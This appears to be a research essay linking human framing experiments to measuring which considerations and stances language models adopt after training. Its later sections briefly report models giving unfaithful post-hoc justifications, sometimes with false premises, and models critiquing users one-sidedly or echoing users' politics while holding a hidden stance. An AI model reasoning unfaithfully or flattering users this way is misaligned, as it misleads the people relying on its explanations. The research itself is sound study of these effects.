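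Suppose a resident scores the rally permit at +2 on free speech and −3 on public order. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the attitude is 1.4 − 0.9 = +0.5, and the resident favours the permit. The local paper then runs a week of stories that stress public order, and the weights become 0.4 and 0.6. The attitude is now 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, so the resident opposes the permit even though both scores are the same as before.

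Framing and opinion change are therefore not alternatives. The paper changed this resident's conclusion by changing the emphasis, just as priming can change a verdict on a president. A researcher who asks whether the stories affected emphasis or opinion has posed a false choice, and would do better to ask which part of the sum moved. Two other changes could also have turned the resident against the permit:

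| | Free speech | Public order | Residents' fear | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stories | 2 × 0.7 | −3 × 0.3 | | +0.5 |
| Weights change | 2 × 0.4 | −3 × 0.6 | | −1.0 |
| An evaluation changes | 2 × 0.7 | −6 × 0.3 | | −0.4 |
| A new consideration arrives | 2 × 0.56 | −3 × 0.24 | −4 × 0.2 | −0.4 |

The third and last rows both show persuasion. In the third, the resident now believes that the rally would be more dangerous. In the last, the resident has learned that some neighbours would be afraid to leave home, and the older considerations each count for proportionally less now that this one has been added.

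In this model, a change of emphasis can also leave the verdict unchanged. If free speech has weight *w* and public order has the rest, this resident's attitude is 2*w* − 3(1 − *w*), or 5*w* − 3, which is zero when *w* = 0.6. The stories lowered *w* from 0.7 to 0.4, below that point. A neighbour with the same evaluations whose *w* fell by the same amount, from 0.95 to 0.65, would go from +1.75 to +0.25 and still favour the permit. Another neighbour might think that an agreed route makes policing easier and score the permit at +1 on public order. No change of weights could turn that person against the permit, because both considerations favour it.

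Emphasis can therefore reverse people's conclusions only if they see reasons on both sides and start out close enough to undecided. A newspaper could change what a whole town talks about while changing the conclusions of only a few residents.

Researchers don't assume that people do these sums in their heads. They can't observe the weights, so they usually ask people how important each consideration is and treat the answers as approximate weights.

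### The Klan rally experiments

Nelson and colleagues used such ratings to explain why their two television stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally produced different levels of tolerance. They compared two possible mechanisms, accessibility (how readily a consideration comes to mind) and perceived importance (how much a person thinks it should count). These can differ, since someone may think of disorder at once but dismiss it as a matter for the police.

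Only perceived importance helped explain the difference in tolerance. The stories did not change how readily free speech came to mind relative to public order. Television reports can differ in many ways besides their frame, but a further experiment that presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service gave the same results.

Later tests had similar results. Slothuus reviewed the research up to 2008 and found that researchers had suggested accessibility as an explanation more often than they had tested it, and that the tests had not supported it. Studies of welfare policy, adoption and doctor-assisted suicide had instead supported perceived importance as the explanation.

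*On the Limits of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001) gives another reason to doubt the accessibility explanation. Participants read articles about a Klan rally that appeared to come from either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. The frames affected opinions when the source was the *Times* but not when it was the *Enquirer*. If framing worked through accessibility, the source should not have mattered, because the same words should bring the same considerations to mind. Participants seem to have judged whether the source was a good guide to what mattered.

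These results are evidence against the simplest reading of Zaller's sampling step, in which an opinion shifts merely because some considerations are easier to recall, but they don't rule it out in every case. Free speech and disorder are such obvious considerations at a Klan rally that every participant may have thought of both, whichever story they were given. A reminder would be more likely to change opinions on a less familiar issue. A laboratory session is also a poor substitute for months of news coverage.

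A study that counts how often people or models mention a consideration may not measure how much weight they give it. In the Klan experiments, framing gave public order more weight in participants' opinions without making it come to mind more readily.

### Changed weights and changed beliefs

Perceived importance did not fully explain framing's effect on opinions in an experiment Slothuus ran in 2004 with students at seven Danish folk high schools, which offer courses without degrees. One group read a newspaper article about a government bill to reduce welfare benefits after six months, headlined "More people to be forced into jobs". A second group read an article about the same bill headlined "New bill creates more poverty", and a control group read about terrorist finance. Both welfare articles gave the same details of the bill and at least a sentence on each side's argument.

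Support for the bill, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), averaged 0.55 among readers of the jobs article, 0.36 among readers of the poverty article and 0.44 in the control group. The two groups of readers were on opposite sides of the midpoint on average. Many participants had also answered a similar question five to fourteen days earlier. Their support rose from 0.44 to 0.54 after the jobs article and fell from 0.43 to 0.38 after the poverty article, while support in the control group barely changed.

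Slothuus then asked participants to rate the importance of five considerations and to say why people receive welfare. The answers to both sets of questions differed between the groups:

| | Jobs article | Poverty article |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of an incentive to work | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Importance of nobody living in poverty | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Importance of limiting the cost | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Belief that recipients are themselves responsible | 0.46 | 0.39 |

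The first three rows concern weights, and the last concerns a belief about the world. The importance of work incentives, the importance of cost and the belief about responsibility each statistically explained part of the difference in support between readers of the two articles. After Slothuus accounted for the measured considerations and beliefs, that difference fell from 0.19 to 0.11. The measured changes therefore explain about 40% of the effect, and the questions did not capture what produced the rest.

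The poverty row shows that readers of the poverty article considered it more important that nobody should be poor, but this change in emphasis had no detectable effect on their opinion of the bill. This is probably because the goal can support either side. People who think jobs are the best way out of poverty can care a great deal about poverty and still want to cut benefits.

The effect also varied with readers' political knowledge, which Slothuus measured with six questions. Among readers with middling scores, the articles produced a difference of 0.31, and both importance and beliefs helped to explain it. Among the most knowledgeable, the difference was 0.16, and only importance helped to explain it. This fits Zaller's account, in which attentive people understand a message but resist its new claims. Among the least knowledgeable, the difference was 0.11, which was not statistically significant.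 There was also no significant effect among people with strong views about economic equality.

These last results are uncertain because the groups are smaller. The least knowledgeable group had only 49 people, so its difference of 0.11 is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the average. Participants also gave all their importance and belief ratings after reading the articles, at about the same time as their opinions, so some may have decided about the bill first and adjusted their reasons to match.

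*News Framing and Public Opinion* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2012) made a similar comparison and also found that frames changed opinions by changing both what people considered important and what they believed. The changes in belief explained more of the effect. What researchers call a framing effect is often partly persuasion, in that the frame changes people's beliefs as well as what they emphasise.

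### Whether emphasis works without new information

Nelson and Willey, whom Slothuus quotes, wanted to reserve the term "framing" for messages that reinterpret what people already know. They would count a message that works by supplying new facts as ordinary persuasion.

Slothuus replied that this definition depends on the reader as well as the text. If a story presents a Klan rally as a threat to public order, readers who have already thought about disorder at rallies give that concern more weight, while readers who haven't gain a new reason to oppose the rally. It would be odd to call the same story a frame for the first group and an argument for the second, so Slothuus counts any effect of a frame on opinion as a framing effect and leaves the mechanism to be determined by experiment.

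In the working paper *Can Citizens Be Framed?* (2015), Leeper and Slothuus argue that many studies of emphasis framing vary emphasis and information together. For example, a story that emphasises the dangers of a rally usually also gives facts about them, such as how many police officers are on duty or what happened last time. When the researchers separated the two, information changed opinions more than emphasis did.

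The Danish welfare articles illustrate the problem, even though Slothuus gave both groups the same facts about the bill. In the jobs article, a minister said that some people refuse to take a job. In the poverty article, the leader of an association of social service managers said that most recipients are highly motivated but lack the skills employers want. These are conflicting claims about the unemployed. Readers of the two articles differed in how much they blamed the unemployed for their situation, as one would expect if they believed what they read.

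A cleaner test would give every participant the same sentences and change only the headline and the order. Even then, the headline or the order might convey information. If an editor puts disorder in the headline, a reader can reasonably infer that the editor, who knows more about the rally, expects trouble. Flusberg and colleagues' view of framing as communication suggests that people often draw such inferences. Emphasis then works partly as evidence, so weights and beliefs are hard to separate in practice, even though they are distinct in the formula.

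The number of opinions that change is another clue. If a story about the rally makes someone care more about public order in general, their opinions on late-night bars or street protests should change too. If it mainly gives them facts about this rally, those opinions should stay the same. But a story can also make public order matter more to someone only when they judge the rally, so a narrow effect doesn't prove that information was responsible.

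The dispute matters for Cohen's distinction between telling people what to think and telling them what to think about. The Klan experiments seemed to show that emphasis alone could move opinions, which would make telling people what to think about a powerful way to change what they think. If much of the effect comes from information, then emphasis alone is weaker than those experiments suggest, and Cohen's distinction is easier to defend.

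### The size of framing effects

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing, with 64,083 participants in total. It measured effects in standard deviations so that studies with different scales could be compared. An effect of 0.41 means that the average scores of two groups differ by 0.41 times the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Outcome | Average effect |
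|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.41 |
| Emotions | 0.47 |
| Behaviour | 0.11 |
| When participants also saw a competing frame | 0.18 |

How many verdicts a shift of 0.41 standard deviations changes depends on where people start. Suppose that attitudes to the rally follow a bell curve. In an evenly split town, moving everyone that far towards the permit would raise support from 50% to 66%, so about one resident in six would change sides. In a town where 84% favoured the permit, moving everyone the same distance against it would lower support only to 72%, so about one in eight would change sides. The other residents' attitudes would move just as far without changing their verdicts.

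These figures largely contradict the older belief, which Slothuus cites, that large numbers of citizens can be "blown from one side of an issue to the very opposite". Framing also has almost no effect on behaviour. Someone who becomes more sympathetic to a policy after reading an article usually won't sign a petition or vote differently because of it.

The size of a framing effect also depends on the comparison used. In Slothuus's experiment, the test statistics imply that readers of the two welfare articles differed by about 0.6 standard deviations. Compared with the control group, the jobs article had an effect of about 0.35 and the poverty article about 0.25. Studies that compare two opposed frames add two effects together, so they will show larger effects than studies that compare one frame with none.

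The average for attitudes also combines all the mechanisms, including frames that changed the weight given to considerations and frames that supplied new facts. It is therefore best understood as an upper limit on the effect of emphasis alone in these experiments.

### Competing frames

The smallest effect on opinions in the meta-analysis, 0.18, occurs when people see opposing frames, which is also the most realistic setting. Outside the laboratory, a person who reads that the rally is a free-speech issue will probably also hear that it threatens public order. Sniderman and Theriault (2004) objected that early experiments had shown people only one side of an argument. When the two researchers presented opposing frames together, people tended to choose the side that fitted their own values.

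Chong and Druckman (2007) examined competition between frames in more detail in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. One of their experiments concerned a proposal to limit a city's growth. They first had a separate group of people rate possible arguments to distinguish strong frames from weak ones. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the proposal, and higher housing costs were a strong argument against it. The weak arguments concerned a sense of community and voters' competence to decide such a technical question.

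Participants then read different combinations of these frames, sometimes with one of them repeated. Two strong frames on opposite sides left opinions close to those of people who had read neither. A strong frame influenced opinions more than a weak one, even when participants saw the weak one more often. Some weak frames pushed people towards the other side, apparently because a poor argument made them think of better arguments against it.

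Slothuus notes that in Chong and Druckman's work, the least knowledgeable participants were sometimes unaffected by a frame they saw once but responded when they saw it again. Repetition seems to help people take in an argument much more than it makes them accept a bad one.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when people saw opposing frames on different days, most gave more weight to the last one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had formed a firm opinion when they read the first frame were more likely to keep that opinion. Opposing frames therefore balance each other most reliably when people see them together.

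### A corpus that contains every frame

The training corpus of a large language model contains civil-liberties essays, police statements, court rulings and angry comments about rallies. It probably includes every common frame for a familiar dispute many times over. Chong and Druckman's results are only partly analogous to this case. A full analogy might suggest that the frames cancel out and leave the model with a moderate position that extra text can hardly move.

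People who read two opposing frames can compare them and reject the weaker one, but pretraining doesn't require a model to make that comparison. Pretraining trains a model to predict each text as it comes, so the model does best if it learns to continue a civil-liberties essay in terms of free speech and a police statement in terms of public order. The model can therefore retain both frames, each tied to its own vocabulary and type of document. A question that mentions worried shopkeepers may then bring out the public-order frame, while one that mentions the constitution may bring out the free-speech frame. Training on opposing frames could leave a model's average answer balanced while making individual answers quite sensitive to wording.

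How often an argument appears probably also matters more for a language model than for people. In Chong and Druckman's experiment, repeating a weak argument did not make it persuasive. The pretraining objective does not separately measure an argument's strength, and a model has to predict a weak argument that appears in thousands of articles. Strong arguments may still have an advantage, because writers repeat them more and accept their conclusions more often, but only to the extent that the training text reflects this.

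The amount of competing text limits how much any addition can affect a model. Suppose a corpus has 60,000 passages presenting rallies as a free-speech issue and 40,000 presenting them as a matter of public order. Adding 200 public-order passages lowers the free-speech share from 60% to 59.9%. In a corpus with only 60 and 40 passages, the same addition would lower it to 20%. The same articles may therefore have a much larger effect in an experiment that trains a small model from scratch on a selected corpus than they would in a commercial model's corpus.

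In continued pretraining, the 200 passages come last, with no opposing text beside them. This resembles the experiments in which people gave more weight to the latest frame, but people do so because they forget earlier frames, whereas further training changes the same parameters that stored the earlier patterns. Developers can reduce the effect by mixing some of the original corpus into the new text, which brings back some of the opposing text.

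The content of the added text should matter as well. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, point out that participants who already know a frame from the news may not respond to it in an experiment. Similarly, another essay on free speech is unlikely to give a model trained on a vast corpus a consideration that the corpus lacked, so any effect should come mostly from changing how much weight the model gives to familiar considerations. But an article about a new law or a recent riot can supply facts that appear nowhere else in the corpus. Experiments that train models on recent or invented events will therefore tend to produce persuasion, so adding familiar arguments about long-standing disputes is a better test of emphasis.

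## Salience, framing and stance defined for a language model

Framing researchers learn which considerations matter to people by asking them to rate each one. A language model can also give ratings, but these may be a poor guide to its other answers. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a small model predict which factual questions its own forecasts of a basketball game would disagree on, for 59 games. They grouped similar questions and compared the predictions with the actual disagreements among nine forecasts of each game. Only 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted and an actual disagreement, compared with 39.2% when the researchers shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels at random. Researchers can more safely define a model's emphasis and stance by what it writes when they ask it the disputed question directly, many times.

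### Definitions that researchers can count

The *salience* of a consideration is the probability that a model's answer raises it. If 45 of 100 answers to the rally question mention public order, its salience is about 0.45. The saliences of different considerations can add up to more than 1, because one answer may raise several. Salience also depends on the length of the answer. All eight models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested covered more of the listed arguments when they had more words, so a fair comparison needs answers of similar length.

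*Framing* is how an answer distributes emphasis among the considerations it raises. Suppose one answer spends 90 words on disorder and 30 on free speech, and another does the reverse. They add equally to the salience of both considerations but frame the rally differently. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measure framing by each argument's share of the words and by which side's argument comes first. The two measures can give different results, since an answer can open with an argument but give it few words.

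A model's *stance* is the distribution of its verdicts over wordings and repeated answers, and the more the verdicts agree, the firmer the stance. The average verdict doesn't show whether the variation comes from chance or from wording. Two models could each support the permit in 62% of their answers, one because it supports the permit 62% of the time under every wording, and the other because it always supports it under 62 of 100 wordings and always opposes it under the other 38. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the answers to three paraphrases into one label, which can hide a two-to-one split. How much wording matters is disputed. *MillStone* (2025) cites one study in which small changes of wording had large effects and another in which large models were consistent across paraphrases and languages.

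A model's reasons and verdicts can vary separately, and some researchers record them separately. *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (2024) records both how far a model agrees with political statements and the "tropes" in its answers, which are justifications that recur across many of them. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes a dataset that deliberately combines the same verdict with different kinds of reasons. For a given side of a proposition, a model has to write three arguments from each of five ideological traditions, even when it is politically unusual to argue for that side from that tradition.

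### Splitting a change in verdicts

To connect emphasis with verdicts, a researcher can assign each answer one *leading consideration*, the one that the answer endorses and gives the most space. Answers that endorse none need a category of their own. Every answer then belongs to exactly one category, and the overall probability of a verdict is

P(verdict) = Σ P(*c*) × P(verdict | *c*)

Here P(*c*) is the share of answers that consideration *c* leads, P(verdict | *c*) is the share of those answers that reach the verdict, and Σ is the sum over all considerations. The formula resembles the expectancy-value model, but its weights are shares of answers, which researchers can count.

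Suppose that public order leads 30% of a model's answers about the rally and free speech leads the other 70%. The model supports the permit in 20% of the answers that public order leads and in 80% of those that free speech leads. Overall support is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. The model then trains on more text, with one of two results:

| | Public order leads | Support when it leads | Free speech leads | Support when it leads | Overall support |
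|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| After, if only emphasis changes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| After, if both change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

In the middle row, support falls by 18 percentage points although the model draws the same conclusions from each consideration as before. In the last row, it falls by 26 points, partly because answers about free speech now support the permit less often.

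The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a difference in 1955. She wanted to know how much of the gap between two populations' death rates came from their different mixes of ages and how much from different death rates at the same age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give her formula for a yes-or-no outcome. In terms of models, it reads:

emphasis part = Σ (change in P(*c*)) × (average of P(verdict | *c*) before and after)

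conditional-verdict part = Σ (change in P(verdict | *c*)) × (average of P(*c*) before and after)

For the last row of the table, the emphasis part is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.15. The conditional-verdict part is 0 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.55 = −0.11. Emphasis therefore accounts for 15 of the 26 points, and changed conclusions about free speech account for the other 11.

Using averages prevents double counting. With the starting values, the two parts would be 18 and 14 points, which add up to 6 too many, because the change in conclusions affects only answers that free speech still leads, and there are fewer of those than before. Another version of Kitagawa's method reports these 6 points separately as an interaction. Averaging divides them equally between the two parts.

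*Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* (Bergeron-Boucher, Oeppen and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to breast cancer in Denmark. One-year survival was 1.62 percentage points lower in the region of Zealand than in Central Denmark, and 45% of the gap arose because Zealand's doctors diagnosed more cancers at a late stage. Stage at diagnosis corresponds to the leading consideration, and survival at a given stage corresponds to the conditional verdict. The researchers repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to see how much of each part of the gap might be due to chance. The same check works for a few hundred answers from a model.

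The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the considerations. "Free speech" covers both the marchers' right to speak and the fear that silences residents. Suppose the model supports the permit in 90% of answers about the marchers and 10% of answers about the residents. If the marchers' share of free-speech answers fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, support among all free-speech answers would fall from 80% to 60%. A researcher who counted the two separately would attribute all 26 points to emphasis, rather than the 15 found with the coarser categories. Broad categories can also hide contradictions. Reber and colleagues describe two forecasts that support the same bet on oil for conflicting reasons. In one, demand keeps rising, while in the other, demand peaks but supply falls even faster. A coder who noted only "oil demand" would treat them as the same.

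So a researcher should fix the list of considerations before looking at the results, and report whether a finer list changes the split.

### Reasons that follow the verdict

The split is descriptive, so it is the same whether the reason led to the verdict or the verdict led to the reason. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which uses a generalised version of Kitagawa's method, points out that the decomposition does not assume any causal order.

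Suppose a model's verdict on the permit determines its emphasis, so that it always leads with free speech when it supports the permit and with public order when it opposes it. Further training directly lowers its support from 62% to 44%. The share of answers that lead with free speech falls by the same amount, while support stays at 100% among those answers and 0% among answers that lead with public order. The formula therefore attributes the whole 18-point fall in support to the change in emphasis, even though that change caused none of it.

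A language model can settle on an answer before it finishes writing out its reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted a small model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer at once. The answer changed in only 32% of cases, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The problems involved multiple choice, mathematics, search and the choice of software tools, so the figure may not carry over to political disputes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could identify a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to change the answer, the model sometimes justified the new answer with false premises, or with true premises that did not imply it. People behave similarly. *LLMs Should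 Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched.

The side a model takes can also affect which arguments it presents. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions. In new conversations, they then described a decision and a user's leaning. The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with the side they had chosen, and in 16% when it matched. Counting only the considerations in these replies would show a difference in emphasis that probably came from a stance.

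There is also evidence that reasons influence verdicts. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), asking for a one-sentence explanation changed how models chose between risky options. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted decisions about coupons. After the model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning, 87% of its probabilities were below 0.02 or above 0.98, whereas without the reasoning they were spread smoothly across the scale.

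In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and varied whether the models reasoned before or after deciding. Models that decided first relied more on consequences, such as the number of lives saved, in their explanations, while models that reasoned first appealed more often to duties and fairness. Yet the models that reasoned first saved the larger group more often, scoring 0.79 out of 1 against 0.64. Across models, reasons given before the decision also predicted decisions better than reasons given afterwards. A researcher using the decomposition should therefore have the model write its reasons first, although the model may already have settled on an answer before writing them.

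According to *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017), a decomposition like this can have a causal meaning if the calculation matches what would happen if someone intervened to set the explanatory variable. For a language model, this intervention would mean fixing the leading consideration and then observing the verdict.

### Hard cases

An answer can raise a consideration only to dismiss it, for example by saying that some residents fear disorder but that the police can easily prevent it. This counts towards the salience of public order, but it doesn't give public order as a reason for the verdict. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan handle this by labelling each argument as asserted, dismissed or absent. The distinction affects their results, because on social issues the models dismissed their opening argument in 9.6% of cases when it was authoritarian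 and in 2.0% when it was libertarian. If training on stories about disorder made a model mention disorder more often only to dismiss it, salience would rise but the distribution of leading considerations would stay the same.

**A refusal to answer.** Declining to take a side is different from answering "no", so the distribution needs a third category. Many researchers leave refusals out. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan dropped 75 of 6,720 responses that were missing because two models refused, and Samway and colleagues asked again up to ten times. Leaving refusals out makes little difference when they are rare, but it can create a false change of stance when they are common. Suppose a model supports the permit in 62 of 100 answers and opposes it in 38. After further training, it refuses to answer in 30 of the cases where it used to support the permit. Support is now 46% of the remaining 70 answers,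 so a researcher who ignored the refusals would report growing opposition even though the number of opposing answers was still 38.

Models that refuse equally often can have quite different stances. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both avoided a verdict in about 88% of their replies to Pradhan and colleagues' policy questions. When the researchers forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%. A model's stance can also change with the type of task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers to disputed questions, argued for either side when assigned one, and took definite sides when asked to judge between arguments. Measurements of stance before and after training therefore have to use the same task.

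Two models can reach different verdicts because they define a word differently. Asked whether China is an autocracy, one model might answer yes because voters cannot remove the Communist Party from power, and another might answer no because it uses the word only for rule by a single person. Their answers could match on every fact about Chinese politics and differ only in the meaning of the word. Counting this as a difference of stance would be misleading, but so would ignoring it, since readers may remember only the "yes" or "no". It is best to ask a second question that replaces the word with a description, such as whether voters can remove the ruling party. If the models give the same answer to that, their disagreement is about language. The debate dataset described above instead includes an explanation of each side and an instruction to treat it as the authoritative meaning.

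**Some facts settle the question.** Suppose a court has already ordered the town to allow the rally. Any answer that mentions the order will support the permit, so raising it amounts to reaching the verdict. If 5% of answers lead with the order and the model supports the permit in 60% of the others, overall support is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62. If training raises the share that lead with the order to 50%, support rises to 0.80. Under the formula, all 18 points count as a change in emphasis, because the conclusion that follows from the order has not changed.

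Whether that description is right depends on what the model could report before the training. If the added text was its first source of information about the order, the training supplied a new belief, which is persuasion. If the model could already describe the order when asked directly, the training only made the order more salient. Researchers can separate these cases by asking the model both factual questions about the order and the disputed question, before and after the training.

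**A model can imitate the author its prompt suggests.** In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, an early model, on 4.8 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They generated 1,000 statements from each about 30 public figures and groups, and used the average sentiment to predict which party's supporters viewed each one more favourably in a national survey. With the best prompt, the predictions were right 97% of the time. GPT-3, a larger model without this training, was right up to 93% of the time when its prompt began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". It could already produce both parties' opinions, and which it produced depended largely on the party named in the prompt.

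An imitator like this complicates the decomposition because training can change which author it imitates by default. Suppose a model supports the permit 90% of the time when it writes like a civil-liberties lawyer and 30% of the time when it writes like a police chief. If it imitates each equally often when asked a neutral question, its overall support is 60%. After training on police statements, it writes like a police chief three-quarters of the time, and support falls to 45%. More of its answers also lead with public order, so the change looks like a change in emphasis. But if support is still 90% and 30% when the prompt names the author, training hasn't changed the model's verdicts when it imitates either author, and the whole effect comes from how often it imitates each one.

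Pradhan and colleagues separate a model's imitation of the user from the influence of its own side by asking each question twice, with a user who leans one way and then with one who leans the other. They score each reply from −4 to +4, where positive numbers favour the side the model took when forced to choose. The average of the two scores measures the influence of the model's side, and half the difference measures how far its replies follow the user. A model that scored +3 with a user who shared its side and −1 with one who did not would get 1 for the influence of its own side and 2 for following the user. A model that only imitated the user would score +4 and −4, which gives 0 on the first measure and 4 on the second.

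A model that almost always matches its users' politics may still have a stance of its own. Ministral 14B followed users' political leanings nearly completely, but a simple classifier applied to its internal activity identified the side it took in a forced choice with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. A balanced average over opposing prompts therefore does not prove that training left a model without a stance.

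### How a model differs from a reader

The human evidence supports the hypothesis only to the extent that models and readers are alike in the relevant ways, and party loyalty is an obvious difference. In Zaller's account, attentive people reject messages that conflict with their party loyalty, which protects their existing opinions. Pretraining gives a model no comparable way to reject an argument, so its verdicts should move more easily than a committed voter's, which counts against the hypothesis. But loyalty also changes people's opinions. Lenz found that voters adopted their party's position after learning it from the news. A model can learn from the same reports which party favours a trade agreement, but it has no party to follow. It therefore lacks one of the ways in which news changes people's verdicts, which favours the hypothesis.

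People also choose what they read and ignore much of it, which may explain why some media experiments found no change of opinion. This explanation doesn't apply to a model, which trains on whatever its developers include. Each article should therefore have a larger effect on a model's emphasis and verdicts than on a person's, which makes a near-zero effect on verdicts less likely.

Chu and colleagues offer some support for treating a model as a very attentive reader. Their models explained 27% of the variation in survey answers, and 33% once the researchers accounted for how many people in each audience followed coronavirus news very closely. But attentive people may also be better at choosing outlets they already agree with, so the result doesn't show that the news persuaded them.

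The best reason to expect pretraining text to change emphasis more than verdicts is that most of the tokens a model learns to predict in a news story describe events or give reasons. A report of fighting at a rally may contain no recommendation, so it teaches a model what people mention when they discuss rallies and only indirectly what they conclude. The difference between the two effects is smaller for editorials. They state their verdict briefly, but a model can learn a simple pattern like "rallies like this should be banned" from few words if many articles repeat it.

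Finally, a reader usually has one opinion on a question, while a model can learn to predict authors on every side. It can therefore get better at predicting opponents of the rally without opposing the rally when asked a neutral question. This favours the hypothesis if plain reporting affects the model's answers more broadly than opinion pieces do, which is plausible because almost any author might describe a rally. But the model can also learn to use new considerations only when predicting one kind of author, in which case neither emphasis nor stance would change much elsewhere.

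This protection is likely to fail when the added text comes overwhelmingly from one side, because the model may then adopt that side's voice by default. After the words "Dr. Fauci is a", about the American official prominent during the pandemic, Jiang and colleagues' Democratic model gave "hero" a probability of 10.4%. The Republican model gave it 2.1% and ranked "liar" first, at 3.0%. The models' verdicts differed with the tweets they were trained on, but political tweets consist largely of verdicts, so training on ordinary news reports might have much less effect.

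## Measuring which considerations a model raises and which side it takes

Early tests of political bias in language models mostly recorded which side a model took. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined headlines written by eleven open models and measured their content (what they mentioned) separately from their style (how favourable the wording was). Neither measurement shows which side a model takes, since a headline can praise the police at a rally without implying that the town was right to allow the rally. Later researchers have measured emphasis in whole answers, one argument at a time.

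### Counting the arguments in an answer

To count the considerations a model raises, a researcher needs a list of the ones it could raise. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used an existing list, in which a professional debater had written up to seven "key points" for each side of a proposal. The list has 243 key points, 127 in favour and 116 against, covering 28 proposals. On the proposal to abolish capital punishment, one key point in favour is that the penalty is irreversible, and one against is that it prevents crime.

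The researchers turned each proposal into a neutral question, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and put it to eight models. Each model answered five times with no word limit and five times at each limit of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked every answer against the key points for its topic and labelled each point as asserted, dismissed or absent.

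*Coverage* is the share of a topic's key points that an answer asserts. With a 1,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881 words on average and Grok 4 wrote 280, and their coverage differed by 8.7 percentage points. Most of that gap came from length. Among answers of similar length, up to 500 words, the standard deviation of coverage across the eight models was less than 3 points.

*Priority* is whether a model still includes an argument when its answer must be short. The idea comes from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, in which Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarise documents at lengths from 10 to 200 words, assuming that models drop the least important information first. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan call a key point "core" for a model if, at every word limit from 50 to 200, at least three of the model's five answers assert it.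 A point is "contextual" if it meets this standard only at some limits, and "marginal" if it appears but never meets it. Depending on the model, 13% to 22% of key points were core, and 26% to 35% never appeared at those lengths.

Models whose choice of arguments varied more between runs had fewer core points, with a correlation of −0.85. A researcher comparing a model before and after further training could therefore mistake a change in consistency for a change in priorities.

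Trienes and colleagues asked models directly to rate the importance of each kind of information, and the ratings did not match what the same models kept in their summaries. Models' own accounts were also a poor guide to their behaviour in Reber and colleagues' forecasting test.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measure framing by *elaboration* (an argument's share of the words) and *position* (which side's argument comes first). When a phrase expresses several arguments, they divide its words equally among the arguments. If a 100-word answer about the rally has 20 words on public order alone, 10 on free speech alone and 6 on both, public order's share is 23% and free speech's is 13%.

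Two people independently checked the automatic labels. On 200 key points, the model's labels agreed with each person's slightly better than the two people's labels agreed with each other. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90 and 0.89 between the model and each person, and 0.85 between the two people. Agreement was lowest on dismissed arguments, at about 80% in every pairing. For elaboration, the two people reviewed the model's word counts instead of making their own. They accepted 88% and 89% of the sentences, but reviewers can overlook errors they would not have made themselves.

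To compare topics, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan matched the two sides of each proposal to political poles where they could. Nineteen social topics set libertarian arguments against authoritarian ones, and nine economic topics set left-wing arguments against right-wing ones. All eight models gave higher priority and more space to libertarian and left-wing arguments than the balance of the list would predict, although Grok 4's economic lean was too small to distinguish from chance. On average, 62.5% of answers on social topics opened with a libertarian argument, and 57.3% of answers on economic topics opened with a left-wing one. The lean was larger on social topics when measured by priority, but larger on economic topics when measured by space.

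The study did not record the models' verdicts, but some of its measures partly depend on them. If one model discusses all ten key points on capital punishment but rejects the five that support it, and another discusses only the other five, both have a coverage of 50%, because coverage leaves out dismissed arguments. When the researchers avoided this problem for elaboration by counting dismissed arguments too, every model still leaned libertarian on the social topics. Leaving those arguments out increased the average lean by just under a third. Most of the lean therefore came from which arguments the models raised and how much space they gave them, and less from their rejection of the other side's arguments.

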